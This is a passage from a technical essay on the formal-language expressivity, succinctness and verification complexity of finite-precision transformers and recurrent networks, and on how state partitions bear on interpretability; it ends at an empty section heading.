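Many language models restrict some attention heads to a fixed window of recent tokens, mainly to save computation. Li and Cotterell (2026) showed that these heads also allow a transformer to recognise more languages. A head that attends only to the previous token adds a second operator to the logic, Y for "yesterday". Yψ is true at a position if ψ is true at the previous position.

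With both kinds of head, a transformer recognises exactly the languages of LTL[P,Y]. "Ends with b" is written Y b, and "contains an a immediately followed by a b" is written P(b ∧ Y a). The thermostat's heating is on if Y(cold ∧ Y cold) is true at the end of the readings, so this transformer can determine whether the heating is on. With local heads alone, a transformer's output depends only on a fixed number of final tokens. It can still determine whether the heating is on, but not whether a long text begins with b.

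A window of one token is more powerful than a larger one. Without position encodings, a head with a window of four can detect that one of the last four letters was a b, but not which one. Li and Cotterell proved that for any window larger than one, even a mixture of local and global heads cannot recognise "ends with b". Their proof allows any number of layers, and replacing a wide window with one-token windows can require more layers.

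In experiments with the same string lengths, mixed models with a window of one had perfect runs on strings of up to 500 letters for all six languages tested from LTL[P,Y]. Models with only global heads started making errors at much shorter lengths on the four of these languages outside LTL[P]. Their best runs were perfect up to 74 letters for "ends with a" and up to 132 for repeated "ab". Neither kind of model fully learned brackets nested two deep, which LTL[P,Y] cannot define.

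The benefit also appeared in a small test on ordinary English. Li and Cotterell trained models the size of GPT-2 small on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and replaced half of the global heads with local ones. With a window of one, the change lowered perplexity by 11.5 to 69.7 points, depending on the type of position encoding. Li and Cotterell acknowledge that larger models or datasets could give a different result.

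With local attention, a transformer can return to an earlier state because it can discard a letter once it leaves the window. Henry and colleagues describe this machine as a partially ordered automaton combined with a second automaton that stores the most recent letters. The machine is still finite-state, but changing the attention pattern produces a different logic even though the number format stays the same.

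### Masking and position encodings

Most transformers let each position attend to itself as well as to earlier positions. Li and Cotterell proved that, without position encodings, this makes the network strictly less powerful than strict masking, which lets each position attend only to earlier ones. If a text begins with bb, both b's start with the same vector and, under ordinary masking, attend only to copies of that vector. They therefore remain identical in every layer, and the network cannot tell one b from two. For ordinary masking, LTL[P] is thus only an upper limit on what the network can recognise. On the task of recognising texts that begin with bb, the best run reached 100% with strict masking and 95.8% without it.

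Tie-breaking also matters if each head attends only to the position with the highest score. *Encoder–Decoder Transformers* (Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, 2026) reports that such transformers match LTL[P] when ties go to the earliest position, but recognise a much larger class of languages, including "ends with b" and brackets nested two deep, when ties go to the latest.

Position encodings add basic facts that a formula can use, such as "the third coordinate of this position's encoding is 0.5". Li and Cotterell proved that this extension is always possible, but in 2025 they left open which facts the common encodings provide. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) shows that at finite precision, rotary encodings, which represent position by angles, eventually repeat. A formula could then refer to a position's place in the cycle. With a cycle of two, for example, it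 could define the texts of even length. This requires an automaton that alternates between two states, so the network would still be finite-state but no longer partially ordered.

Encodings can also make a network less capable. Park, Park and Hwang proved in *On the Expressive Power of Floating-Point Transformers* (2026) that any non-trivial encoding added to the token vectors can reduce what a floating-point transformer can represent. In E2M1, adding 4 to either 0.5 or 1 gives 4 after rounding, so two different tokens can become the same. In Li and Cotterell's 2026 experiments, rotary encodings lowered the best accuracy of global-only models on repeated "ab" from 97.2% to 61.3%.

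A perfect test score can be misleading. A model with rotary encodings, only local heads and a window of four scored 100% on brackets nested two deep, at every tested length up to 500. Its five layers can reach back at most 20 tokens, so an error near the start of a long string cannot affect its answer. The score must therefore depend on which strings were in the test.

### The order of addition

The theorem also depends on how the computer adds numbers. The limit on attention span relies on the softmax denominator growing with the length of the text. If the computer adds from left to right and rounds after each addition, the denominator may stop growing.

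Suppose a head gives every letter the same score and does all its additions in BF16. The total counts the letters but stops growing at 256, because 257 rounds back down. Each weight then stays at 1/256 however long the text is. Suppose also that each a adds 1/256 to the head's output and each b subtracts 1/256. During a block of 512 a's, the running sum rises to 1 and stays there. A block of 512 b's then lowers it to −1, and another block of a's brings it back to 1.

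A network that accepts a text when this sum is positive would accept after every block of a's and reject after every block of b's, however many blocks there were. A partially ordered automaton would need a new state for each block, but it has only finitely many states. The network therefore recognises a language outside LTL[P], even though every number in it has 16 bits. Real chips usually add in higher precision, so the effect would require longer blocks, of about 33 million letters each in FP32.

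Park and colleagues found that with left-to-right addition, an attention layer without masking or position encodings can detect the order of its input tokens from the third one onwards, provided they are all different. In exact arithmetic, it could not detect their order at all.

Ahvonen and colleagues prevent this by always adding numbers from smallest to largest. They show that the result then depends only on how often each number occurs, up to some fixed cap. LTL[P] can count up to a fixed cap, so the translation works under this rule even if the weights never vanish. *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (2025) instead leaves the sums inside attention unrounded. Ahvonen and colleagues report that such transformers match LTL[P] with counting operators added, so these transformers can compare the number of a's with the number of b's.

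"Fixed precision" alone therefore doesn't determine which logic describes a transformer, because the answer also depends on the order of addition.

### What the formulas assert

If the theorem's assumptions hold, a researcher could in principle translate a trained network into LTL[P] and read the resulting formula. In the appendix to their 2025 paper, Li and Cotterell define simulating part of a network as having, for each coordinate d and each floating-point value f, a formula that is true at exactly those positions where coordinate d equals f. The intermediate statements would therefore be about numerical values, such as "coordinate 17 in layer 3 is 0.5", rather than about properties of the text, such as "this word is a verb" or "a bracket is still open".

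The E2M1 neuron with weights 2 and −0.5 and a constant of 0.5 shows what such a formula looks like. Call its inputs x and y. Each has 15 possible values, which makes 225 pairs, and 18 of them produce the output 2. The formula for "the output is 2" lists all 18:

(x is 1.5 and y is 2) or (x is 1 and y is 0) or (x is 0 and y is −4) or …

For all these pairs, the neuron's own calculation, 2x − 0.5y + 0.5, comes to about 2 after rounding. The formula replaces this short calculation with a list of its results. If x and y stood for something in the text, a reader could not tell what it was from the list, and would not come to understand the neuron by reading it.

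The translation then replaces "x is 1.5" with the formula for that value in the layer below, and continues down to the letters. The finished formula looks symbolic because it contains only letters, connectives and P, but its structure still follows the arithmetic case by case, and it can be exponentially larger than the network. The method works for any weights, including random ones.

A much shorter formula may exist. For the network that learned to recognise texts beginning with b, P(b ∧ ¬P(a ∨ b)) gives the correct answer for every test text. Li and Cotterell knew this formula because they chose the task. Nobody has such a formula for a model trained on ordinary text, and the theorem doesn't provide a practical way to find one.

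The proof partitions each coordinate's values as finely as possible, putting each value in its own group and using the number as the label. This keeps all the information but doesn't simplify it. A readable description would have to merge values whose differences don't affect what the network does later. The number format doesn't determine which values can be merged, because that depends on the weights.

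## The size of equivalent discrete descriptions

The translation into LTL[P] can produce a formula exponentially larger than the network. A better method might give a shorter formula, or another formalism, such as finite-state machines or programs made of logical rules, might allow a smaller description. Theorists study succinctness by comparing the sizes of the smallest descriptions of the same language in different formalisms.

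Equivalent discrete descriptions can differ greatly in size. For example, a formula and a deterministic finite-state machine can both describe the texts of a's and b's whose tenth letter from the end is b. The formula, evaluated at the last letter, is a b preceded by nine Y's, each of which moves back one position. The machine needs 1,024 states, because the text could end at any point and the machine must always keep a record of the last ten letters. For the twentieth letter from the end, the formula needs ten more symbols, while the machine needs more than a million states.

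Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that, for some transformers, the smallest temporal-logic formula or recurrent network for the same language is exponentially larger, and the smallest finite-state machine is doubly exponentially larger. Doubly exponential growth follows 2^(2^n), which is 16 for n = 2, 65,536 for n = 4 and about 10^77 for n = 8. The temporal logic here is full LTL, which is richer than LTL[P] because it includes the operators "since" and "until".

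### A counter built from attention

The proof uses transformers with unique hard attention, in which each head copies the vector of the single highest-scoring position and a fixed rule breaks ties.

In the paper's example, with N = 4, the network accepts texts that count from 0 to 15 in binary, with a letter after each number:

0000a#0001b#0010c#0011b# … #1111b#

Only certain letters may follow each other. After a or c comes b, and after b comes a or c.

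The network checks the counting at each #. It first collects the four bits just before the #. An attention head then finds the most recent earlier # and copies the four bits stored there. The remaining layers test whether the new number is the old one plus 1. In binary, adding 1 turns the 1s at the right end into 0s and the next 0 into a 1, as when 0011 becomes 0100. A second head compares each letter with the most recent earlier letter, and further checks confirm that the text starts at 0000 and ends at 1111.

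An accepted text has 16 blocks of six symbols, or 96 symbols. For an N-bit counter, the network only has to compare N pairs of bits, so its size is polynomial in N. The accepted texts, however, have 2^N blocks, which at N = 20 comes to about 23 million symbols.

This counter reaches only 2^N. To reach 2^(2^N), Bergsträßer and colleagues restart it at zero after each full pass and treat each pass as one row of a grid with 2^N columns. At each #, another head attends to the most recent earlier # with the same counter value, which is in the same column of the previous row. The attention score depends on the number of matching bits and is highest for a complete match. The network can then enforce rules between rows as well as within them.

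Such rules can force each row to hold a binary number one larger than the number in the row before. A row of 16 cells can hold a 16-digit binary number, so a grid that goes through every value needs at least 65,536 rows. In the actual proof, each row records the memory of a small Turing machine at one step as it counts. For every n, this gives a transformer of size polynomial in n whose shortest accepted text has at least 2^(2^n) symbols.

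### Lower and upper limits on size

Any equivalent description must also accept a text of that length and nothing shorter, which forces it to be large:

- If a finite-state machine accepts anything, it accepts some text with fewer symbols than the machine has states. A longer text would take it through some state twice, and a shorter text could skip the part in between. The machine therefore needs more than 2^(2^n) states.
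- A recurrent network with b bits of hidden state is equivalent to a machine with 2^b states, so it needs more than 2^n bits.
- The shortest text that satisfies an LTL formula is at most exponentially long in the size of the formula, so the formula's size must be exponential in n.

For n = 20, the recurrent network needs about a million bits, or 65,536 numbers of 16 bits each, which is large but feasible to build. The number of states the finite-state machine needs is 315,653 digits long.

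These examples are close to the worst case. Bergsträßer and colleagues showed how to convert any transformer of this type into an LTL formula of at most exponential size, whereas the earlier method was doubly exponential. A standard conversion from LTL to finite-state machines adds a second exponential. In the other direction, every LTL formula has an equivalent transformer that is only polynomially larger.

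The conversion to LTL works much like the translation into LTL[P], but it uses a separate formula for each possible vector. With vectors of 8,192 numbers at 16 bits each, a layer would need up to 2^131,072 formulas.

A simple look-up in a text of practical length is enough to produce the gap in size between transformers and finite-state machines. Suppose a text assigns a letter, a or b, to each of the 1,024 ten-bit numbers in order, and then repeats the list. A small hard-attention transformer can check the repetition by looking up each number in the first list. A finite-state machine can't reread the first list, so it needs a different state for each of the 2^1,024 (about 10^308) possible first lists. At 12 symbols per entry, the whole text has 24,576 symbols, which fits easily into a current context window.

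Even the smallest finite-state machine for this task has too many states to list, yet the sentence "the second list repeats the first" describes the behaviour completely. The size of the machine is therefore a poor measure of how hard a behaviour is to understand.

### Fixed precision and soft attention

Bergsträßer and colleagues define their transformers with exact fractions, but state that the results also hold with a fixed number of bits per value, whatever the input length, provided the order of the arithmetic operations is fixed. With hard attention, a head copies one existing vector instead of adding up contributions from the whole text. Attention scores may need more bits, but they are only used to rank positions. Values therefore grow only from layer to layer, and the number of bits they need is polynomial in the size of the network.

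Real transformers use softmax attention, which adds up contributions from many positions. It is still unknown how succinct these transformers are at fixed precision. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, gave a partial answer for transformers that round every result, including those inside attention. Such a transformer has an equivalent past-only formula of at most exponential size. If it accepts anything, it accepts a text of at most exponential length, which rules out the doubly exponential counter. The exponential limit is tight, because one layer with p-bit numbers can recognise the texts with at least 2^p a's.

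### Checking whether a transformer accepts anything

Whether a network could ever produce a certain output is a question about all its possible inputs. The basic version of this question, called non-emptiness, is whether the network accepts any text at all. Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that non-emptiness is EXPSPACE-complete for hard-attention transformers. EXPSPACE is the class of problems that can be solved with memory exponential in the size of the problem's input, and a complete problem is one of the hardest in its class.

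The proof that the problem is in EXPSPACE converts the transformer into an LTL formula of exponential size. A known algorithm can test such a formula with memory polynomial in the formula's size, and therefore exponential in the transformer's size.

The proof that testing non-emptiness is as hard as any problem in EXPSPACE uses the grid again. Any computation with 2^N memory cells can be written out with one row per step and one column per cell. Whether a row correctly follows from the previous one depends only on neighbouring cells, so a transformer of size polynomial in N can check the whole grid. That transformer accepts some text exactly when the computation can end successfully. A fast test for non-emptiness would therefore give a fast solution to every problem in EXPSPACE. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm can test non-emptiness in less than doubly exponential time.

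Deciding whether two of these transformers accept the same texts is equally hard, since one of the two could be a transformer that accepts nothing. For deterministic finite-state machines, both questions can be answered in time polynomial in the number of states, but converting the transformer to such a machine produces an enormous number of states.

The difficulty depends on details of the attention. If every head attends only to earlier positions and breaks ties by choosing the leftmost one, the conversion needs only the operator P, and the complexity of non-emptiness drops to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions an algorithm can check in exponential time.

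With more precision, no algorithm may exist at all. Yang and colleagues studied transformers that round everywhere except inside attention, which lets them compare exact counts. A text can then encode whole numbers by how often each letter occurs. For example, the text

xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY

has two x's, three y's and six z's, and so encodes 2 × 3 = 6. The capital letters help the network check that all the blocks have the right size. By combining such texts, Yang and colleagues built a two-layer transformer for any given polynomial equation, which accepts some text exactly when the equation has a solution in whole numbers. Mathematicians have known since the 1970s that no algorithm can decide this for every equation, so none can decide non-emptiness for these transformers either.

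Rounding inside attention caps the counts and makes the question decidable. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) reports the same pattern for another group of transformers, where non-emptiness (whether the transformer accepts any input) is undecidable at logarithmic precision but decidable in fixed-width arithmetic. Finite precision therefore helps with analysing inputs of unlimited length, although a decidable problem can still take too long to solve in practice.

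### Boolean network logic

A finite-state machine needs a separate entry for every state, which is why its description grows so fast. A program of logical rules avoids this by treating each bit separately. Ahvonen, Heiman and Kuusisto (2023), in *Descriptive complexity for neural networks via Boolean networks*, translate floating-point networks into such programs. In their Boolean network logic, each variable is 0 or 1 and has a rule for its next value, and all the variables change at once. Slides for a seminar of the same title, by Ahvonen and Heiman (2023), give this example:

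X becomes Y and Z,

Y becomes not X,

Z becomes X or Z.

If X, Y and Z start as 001, the program moves through 011, 111 and 101, then returns to 001. Another program in the slides counts through all patterns of n bits. It has n rules, whereas a list of its states would have 2^n entries.

The networks in the theorem may have any wiring, including loops, and any activation function made of polynomial pieces, such as ReLU. Consider a network with v neurons and e connections, where no neuron has more than m connections. If the number format and the activation functions are fixed:

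- the equivalent program has a size at most proportional to v + e,
- the program simulates one step of the network in a number of rounds at most proportional to log m.

The logarithm arises because a program can add many products in pairs, all at the same time, so 4,096 products take 12 rounds of additions. For binary formats of different widths, the size limit also grows with r^4, where r is the number of digits in the significand or the exponent, whichever is larger. The reverse translation increases the size even less. A program of size s whose rules nest at most d operations deep becomes a network with a number of neurons proportional to s. The network needs a number of steps proportional to d for each round of the program.

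The theorem does not directly cover transformers, because attention multiplies activations together. The same method should work for a transformer with a limited window, since it also uses floating-point arithmetic.

An exact discrete description of an arbitrary network could not reasonably be much more compact than this. Ahvonen and colleagues note that if size is ignored, a single Boolean function trivially describes any network with finitely many inputs and one output. Their result is informative because it limits size and time, and the slides present it as a step towards explaining networks.

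The program stays small because it copies the arithmetic. It represents each digit of each number by a group of Boolean variables and has a set of rules for each multiplication and each addition. For the E2M1 neuron that computes 2x − 0.5y + 0.5, it would have rules for two multiplications and two additions, with variables for facts such as "the second digit of 2x is 1". This is better than listing the 18 input pairs that produce the output 2, because it preserves the structure of the calculation. But a reader learns no more about what x stands for from the digits than from the list. For a network with a billion connections, the program would contain a billion multiplications written out in logic.

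Translating a network into a program and back can also change its units. Ahvonen and colleagues use this round trip to replace a network's activation functions with almost any others, though the number of neurons grows polynomially. The new functions can even be linear, because rounding makes the network non-linear, as it did in OpenAI's digit classifier. The new network produces the same outputs after a delay, but its neurons compute different things. Exact equivalence is therefore not enough to determine which set of units is the meaningful one.

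Neither conversion therefore reliably makes a network easier to interpret. The Boolean program has a manageable size, but its variables are no easier to interpret than the weights and activations they replace. The states of a finite-state machine might be easier to interpret if there were few of them, but in the worst case there are too many to list.

### Verifying quantised feedforward networks

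A feedforward network has inputs of a fixed size, so in any fixed finite-precision format an algorithm could in principle try them all. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) examines whether such networks are easier to check in finite formats than with exact fractions. Checking a network here means deciding whether any input that meets a given condition leads to an output of a specified kind, such as an unsafe one.

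With exact fractions and linear conditions, such as x + 2y ≤ 3, the problem is NP-complete. Checking a proposed solution is quick, but no known method always finds one quickly. A solution can be a list of which ReLU neurons are active. Once that list is fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming can find a suitable input in polynomial time.

In a finite format, the solution can be the input itself, and running the network once checks it. Finding that input is still NP-complete, because a network with simple weights can encode a hard logical puzzle. For example, if x is 0 or 1, max(0, 1 − x) computes "not x". The whole encoding needs only small numbers such as 0, 1/2 and 1, plus enough bits to count the parts of the puzzle.

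The answer changes when the conditions can refer to individual bits and the number format is a separate part of the problem:

| Arithmetic | Linear conditions | Bit-level conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fractions | NP-complete | Not applicable |
| Network already in a finite format | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Format specified separately: fixed-point, or floating-point with a constant exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
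| Format specified separately: any floating-point | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with polynomial memory, and researchers generally believe it is larger than NP. The increase arises because a separately specified width can be enormous, since seven digits are enough to specify 1,000,000-bit numbers. Ordinary 8- or 16-bit formats have little to do with the increase. General floating-point formats may be harder still, because adding two numbers requires shifting one to match the other's exponent, and the shift can then be exponentially long.

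Discreteness can also make a problem harder. Alsmann and colleagues point out that linear programming takes polynomial time over the real numbers but becomes NP-complete when some of the variables must be whole numbers. An algorithm can move smoothly towards the best real solution, but rounding that solution to the nearest whole numbers may violate a constraint.

For feedforward networks with linear conditions, then, finite precision doesn't change the problem's complexity class. But Alsmann and colleagues cite work by Jia and Rinard (2021) showing that a guarantee proved for exact arithmetic can fail for the rounded network that actually runs.

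### Worst cases and trained networks

One objection is that these are worst cases, and that training may produce much simpler networks. Bergsträßer and colleagues hand-designed the transformer with the doubly exponential counter, and they say the evidence is mixed on whether training can find such succinct transformers. In *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*, Kamath, Artzi and colleagues (2026) gave Bergsträßer and colleagues' paper one of the conference's two top awards "notwithstanding critiques", and said they hoped it would prompt empirical work on succinctness.

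Some evidence supports the objection. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, compared the predictions of seven theories with the performance of trained transformers. Predictions that a task would be hard were much more accurate than predictions that it would be easy. The latter often relied on handcrafted constructions that training may never find. Henry and colleagues analysed an idealised learner that tries random weights until some fit the training data. This learner tends to find functions that a small network could compute, because a large network can represent each of them in many ways. Actual training works differently, but it may have a similar bias.

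The context window also prevents a deployed model from reaching the most extreme cases. With N = 4, a grid that counts through all 65,536 values needs at least 6.3 million symbols, too many for a window of a million tokens.

But transformers do learn look-up, which already requires a huge finite-state machine. Altabaa and colleagues proved that C-RASP, the counting-based programming language, needs programs of exponential size for a retrieval task that softmax transformers solve efficiently. They observed the same gap in trained transformers. They also trained small transformers to follow a chain of look-ups through a text, and these transformers still worked on texts longer than those in training. So at least one kind of large size gap also occurs outside handmade examples.

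Even where a small description exists, finding it can take a lot of computation. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) proposes approximating a one-layer transformer by a finite-state machine with numerical weights on its transitions. The method starts from a table with one row and one column for every string up to a chosen length. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens and a limit of two tokens, the table would have about 3 × 10^20 entries. Practical methods can do much better than the worst case suggests. According to Bergsträßer and colleagues, engineers have made substantial progress in verifying feedforward networks, even though the problem is NP-complete, but transformers remain largely out of reach.

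The objection is right that a succinctness theorem cannot establish the size of the smallest description of a particular trained model. Researchers have extracted small automata from some trained networks. But if a trained model has a short description, it is because of what its weights compute, not because of its number format. Finding that description requires deciding which bit-level states to treat as the same, and the exact translations described here do not include that step.

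## Choosing which states count as the same

Any set of bit patterns can be a group, so it is easy to divide a network's states into groups. A partition gives a useful symbolic description only if it is:

- closed, meaning that the present group and the next input always determine the next group (otherwise, a reader has to go back to the exact numbers to find out what happens next),
- small enough for a person to write down and check,
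- relevant to the output, so that knowing the group helps to predict what the network does,
- intelligible, so that a person can say what the members of a group have in common without listing them.

In a deterministic machine, putting each bit-level state in its own group always gives a closed partition that determines the output. Like the translation into LTL[P], this partition uses the numbers as labels and doesn't simplify anything. Finite precision makes the number of groups finite but doesn't otherwise improve the partition. Putting all the states in a single group also gives a closed partition, but it doesn't distinguish between any of them.

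### A twelve-state network

A recurrent network that stores one E2M1 number, h, shows how one of these conditions can hold without another. The network starts at h = 1 and reads a string of 0s and 1s. On a 0, it multiplies h by 1.5 and rounds the result, with a cap at 6. On a 1, it changes h to −h. Its output is the sign of h.

Repeated 0s take h from 1 to 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, where it stays. Rounding turns 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 into 2 and 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 into 4. Each of these six magnitudes can be positive or negative, so the network can reach 12 of the format's 15 values.

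| Partition | Groups | What the group records | Closed? | Determines the output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each value separately | 12 | Everything below | Yes | Yes |
| Sign | 2 | Whether the number of 1s is odd | Yes | Yes |
| Exact magnitude | 6 | The number of 0s, up to five | Yes | No |
| Magnitude below or above 1.75 | 2 | Whether there have been at least two 0s | No | No |

The sign partition meets all four conditions. A 0 leaves the sign of h unchanged and a 1 reverses it, so h is positive exactly when the number of 1s is even, which describes everything the network outputs.

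The magnitude partition is closed as well. Each 0 raises the magnitude by one step until it reaches 6, and a 1 leaves it unchanged. A researcher could read the number of 0s, up to five, from h without error, but the output never depends on this count.

The partition at 1.75 is not closed. After a 0, a magnitude of 1 becomes 1.5 and stays below the boundary, while a magnitude of 1.5 becomes 2 and crosses it. Knowing only that the magnitude is below 1.75 is therefore not enough to predict the next group. Moving the boundary to 1.25 solves this, because the group then depends only on whether there has been any 0.

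Closure eliminates almost every partition, but it doesn't select a single one. There are 2,047 ways to divide twelve states into two groups, and only the divisions by sign and by magnitude at 1.25 are closed. Allowing any number of groups gives 4,213,597 partitions, of which 27 are closed. Only six of the 27 determine the output. All six record the sign, and they differ in how far they also count the 0s.

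The number format has little effect on which partition is useful. In FP32, with a cap at the largest finite number, the same network could reach 440 states instead of 12. In exact arithmetic without a cap, it could reach infinitely many. But the sign partition has two groups and is closed in all three cases.

### Refining a partition

Splitting groups can repair a partition that is not closed. With the boundary at 1.75, the partition is not closed because 1 and 1.5 share a group. Separating them gives a closed partition whose three groups record whether there have been no 0s, one 0, or at least two. Someone who starts by asking whether the magnitude is 6 has to split much further. Predicting a 6 requires knowing whether the magnitude is now 4, predicting a 4 requires knowing whether it is now 3, and so on until all six magnitudes are separate. A person chooses the starting question, and the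 network's rule determines which further distinctions it requires.

Shalizi and Moore describe thermodynamics in a similar way in *What Is a Macrostate?*. A macrostate, such as a gas at a certain temperature and pressure, is a group of many microscopic arrangements. They argue that macrostates depend both on what people can observe and on how the system behaves. A physicist groups the arrangements by the chosen observations, then refines this partition until knowing the current group is enough to predict later ones. The result is the unique maximal partition that fits those observations and has this property.

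For a system with random steps, such as a language model that samples its tokens, the corresponding condition is strong lumpability. All the states in a group must have the same total probability of moving to any given other group. According to the Kemeny–Snell theorem, as stated in *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026), this condition holds if and only if past groups add no information about the future once the present group is known, whatever the initial probabilities of the states.

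If coin flips supply the inputs to the twelve-state network, the sign partition meets this condition, because every state has a 1/2 chance of changing sign. The partition at 1.75 does not meet it, because the chance of crossing the boundary on the next step is 0 from a magnitude of 1 and 1/2 from a magnitude of 1.5.

Large systems can have small partitions of this kind. In the Ehrenfest model of diffusion, one randomly chosen ball at each step moves from its box to the other of two boxes. With 100 balls there are 2^100 arrangements, but the number of balls in the first box has only 101 possible values, and the current number is enough to predict the probabilities of later ones.

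Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) compare such self-contained levels to software in *Software in the natural world*. When a program runs c = a + b, the value of c depends on a and b, but not on the spins of the electrons in the transistors. They found that self-contained levels form a lattice, an ordering that shows which descriptions are coarser versions of others. In the twelve-state network, counting 0s up to two is a coarser version of counting them up to three. But neither the sign nor the magnitude is a coarser version of the other, so the ordering gives no reason to prefer either.

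### The smallest machine with the same behaviour

One natural starting point is to group states by what the network will output. Two input strings are equivalent if adding the same ending to both always produces the same output. For the twelve-state network, 1 and 0100 are equivalent because each contains one 1, but 1 and 11 are not. John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the late 1950s that if the strings fall into finitely many equivalence classes, those classes are the states of the smallest deterministic machine with that behaviour. Any other machine of the same size with the same behaviour differs only in the names of its states.

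The same idea applies to internal states. Kolen's *Fool's Gold* (1993) uses the standard textbook definition that two states are the same if and only if they produce the same outputs for all possible future inputs. One can find the sets of equivalent states by grouping states with the same output, then splitting groups until the partition is closed. The twelve-state network needs no splitting because the sign partition is already closed.

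This is the smallest closed partition that determines the output. But it depends only on behaviour, so it can't distinguish between different ways of producing that behaviour, and those differences matter to researchers who want to know how a network works. The network from the earlier parity example, which replaces h with 1 − h each time it reads a 1, has the same two-state minimal machine as the twelve-state network. So does a network that counts 1s in a cycle of four and reports whether the count is odd.

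The theorem also doesn't give the states meaningful labels. It gives a machine with two states that swap at every 1, and a person has to recognise that they stand for "even" and "odd". The numbers inside the network may not help, because a network can encode the same symbols in many ways. In *Invariants for Neural Automata*, Uria-Albizuri, Carmantini and colleagues (2023) studied networks built to carry out symbolic computations under an arbitrary numerical code. Changing the code can alter the network's average activation without changing the computation. They proved that the measurements that stay the same under every recoding are those that depend only on which symbols are the same as each other.

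Exact equivalence is also very strict for a language model, which outputs a probability for each of 100,000 or more tokens. Two states count as different if any continuation makes their outputs differ, even in the last bit of one probability. The minimal machine could therefore be almost as large as the bit-level one, even outside the worst cases for automaton size.

Allowing small differences can also make it impossible to group states consistently. Suppose two states count as the same if their probabilities never differ by more than one percentage point. State A may be within one point of B, and B within one point of C, while A and C are two points apart. A and B should share a group, and so should B and C, but A and C should not. No partition can satisfy all three requirements, so somebody has to decide where to put the boundary.

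### Sensitive dependence

In the early 1990s, researchers began extracting finite-state machines from trained recurrent networks. They clustered the hidden states, treated each cluster as one state and recorded the transitions between clusters. Kolen argued that this could produce illusory machines, because some networks quickly separate states that start close together.

Kolen ran a network with three hidden units from 1,000 starting points inside a ball of radius 0.01. The network's output was A or B, depending on whether the first unit was below zero. All the points produced A at first and B after one step. By the seventh step some produced A and others B, and by the fiftieth they had spread across the whole region that the network visits. If all 1,000 starting points were treated as one state, that state would seem to lead to different outputs at random, although the network was deterministic.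 Kolen concluded that this apparent randomness eventually arises however finely one divides the space.

One of Kolen's other examples shows that this conclusion is not quite right on a real computer. The rule x → 2x mod 1 doubles x and drops the whole-number part, so the gap between two nearby values doubles at each step. Suppose a computer stores x as eight binary digits after the point, which gives 256 states. Each step removes the first digit and shifts the rest to the left, so 0.10110011 becomes 0.01100110. Let the output be A if the first digit is 0 and B if it is 1.

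Grouping the states by their first digit does not give a closed partition, because the next group depends on the second digit. Grouping them by their first two digits fails because the next group depends on the third, and the same problem continues up to seven digits. Grouping them by all eight digits gives a closed partition, but it puts every state in its own group. No coarser partition is enough to predict all the outputs, because any two states differ in some digit, and that digit eventually determines an output. The minimal machine therefore has 256 states, and with 16 digits it would have 65,536.

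Finite precision thus answers Kolen's argument only if each bit pattern counts as a separate state, and that partition is useless as a summary. Finite precision also changes the long-run behaviour. The 8-bit version reaches 0 within eight steps and stays there, while in exact arithmetic most starting values never settle.

However, sensitive dependence makes a partition fail only if it moves states from the same group into different groups. In the parity network, the gap between two positive values of h grows by half at every 0 in exact arithmetic, but this growth never changes a sign. In Jones's feedback experiments, some loops separated nearby states and others pulled them together, so a researcher has to check which a particular network does.

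### The observer's regions

Kolen's other argument concerns a point that rotates at a steady speed, like a white dot on a bicycle wheel. An observer checks the point at regular intervals and writes "l" if it is left of a dividing line and "r" if it is right of it. Each turn produces a run of r's followed by a run of l's, and the lengths of the two runs differ by at most one. Kolen treated the sequences from points with different speeds as the sentences of a language. No finite-state machine can recognise this language, just as none can recognise a's followed by equally many b's, but a context-free grammar can describe it because it can match pairs of counts.

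If the observer uses three regions instead, each sentence has three runs of nearly equal length. A context-free grammar can't match all three lengths, so the language needs a context-sensitive grammar, which is more powerful. The rotating points are the same in both cases. Kolen concluded that the complexity comes from how the system is observed, and that only the researcher's bias makes a continuous system equivalent to a finite automaton.

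In a fixed number format, this difference between grammars disappears. There are only finitely many angles and speeds, so runs have a maximum length (unless the point is standing still), and a finite-state machine can recognise either language. But the description still depends on the choice of regions.

For example, suppose the point has 256 possible angles and advances by 16 of them between observations. With two equal regions, every turn gives eight r's and eight l's, and the smallest machine that predicts the readings has 16 states. With three regions of nearly equal size, one region gets six readings per turn and the other two get five each. Which region gets six depends on the starting angle, so the smallest machine has 3 × 16 = 48 states.

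The argument is weaker for a network's behaviour than for its internal states. A rotating point has no output until an observer defines one, whereas a language model outputs probabilities for the next token. The minimal machine for those outputs doesn't depend on where a researcher draws boundaries inside the network, but the researcher still has to choose boundaries to describe the internal states.

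### Generating partitions

Mathematicians who study dynamical systems have a stricter standard for replacing numbers with symbols. Atmanspacher and beim Graben explain it in *Contextual Emergence of Mental States from Neurodynamics* using the infinite sequence of groups that a system passes through, past and future. A partition of states into groups is generating if exact states and sequences correspond one to one and nearby states have similar sequences. The symbols then preserve all the information about the original system.

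The doubling rule gives a simple example. If we divide the numbers from 0 to 1 at 1/2 and write 0 for the lower half and 1 for the upper half, the sequence of symbols is the binary expansion of the starting value. Each step discards the first digit, so only the current and later symbols matter. If we ignore values on a boundary, the whole sequence identifies the starting value exactly. But a single symbol doesn't determine the next one, so a partition can be generating without being closed.

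The sign partition of the parity network is closed but not generating, because even a complete record of the inputs and signs from some point onwards would not show whether h had started at 1 or at 4. Losing this difference is useful because it never affects the output. A generating partition keeps every difference that the symbols can eventually distinguish, including those that a readable description should leave out.

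Atmanspacher and beim Graben note that generating partitions are generally hard to find, although some well-behaved systems have ones for which the probability of the next symbol depends only on the present symbol. They asked when descriptions of mental states fit descriptions of brain states, and they argue that mental descriptions based on generating partitions are compatible with one another, while those based on other partitions may not be. On a computer, a generating partition always exists, since each bit pattern can go in its own group, but that partition again simplifies nothing.

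### Properties and representations

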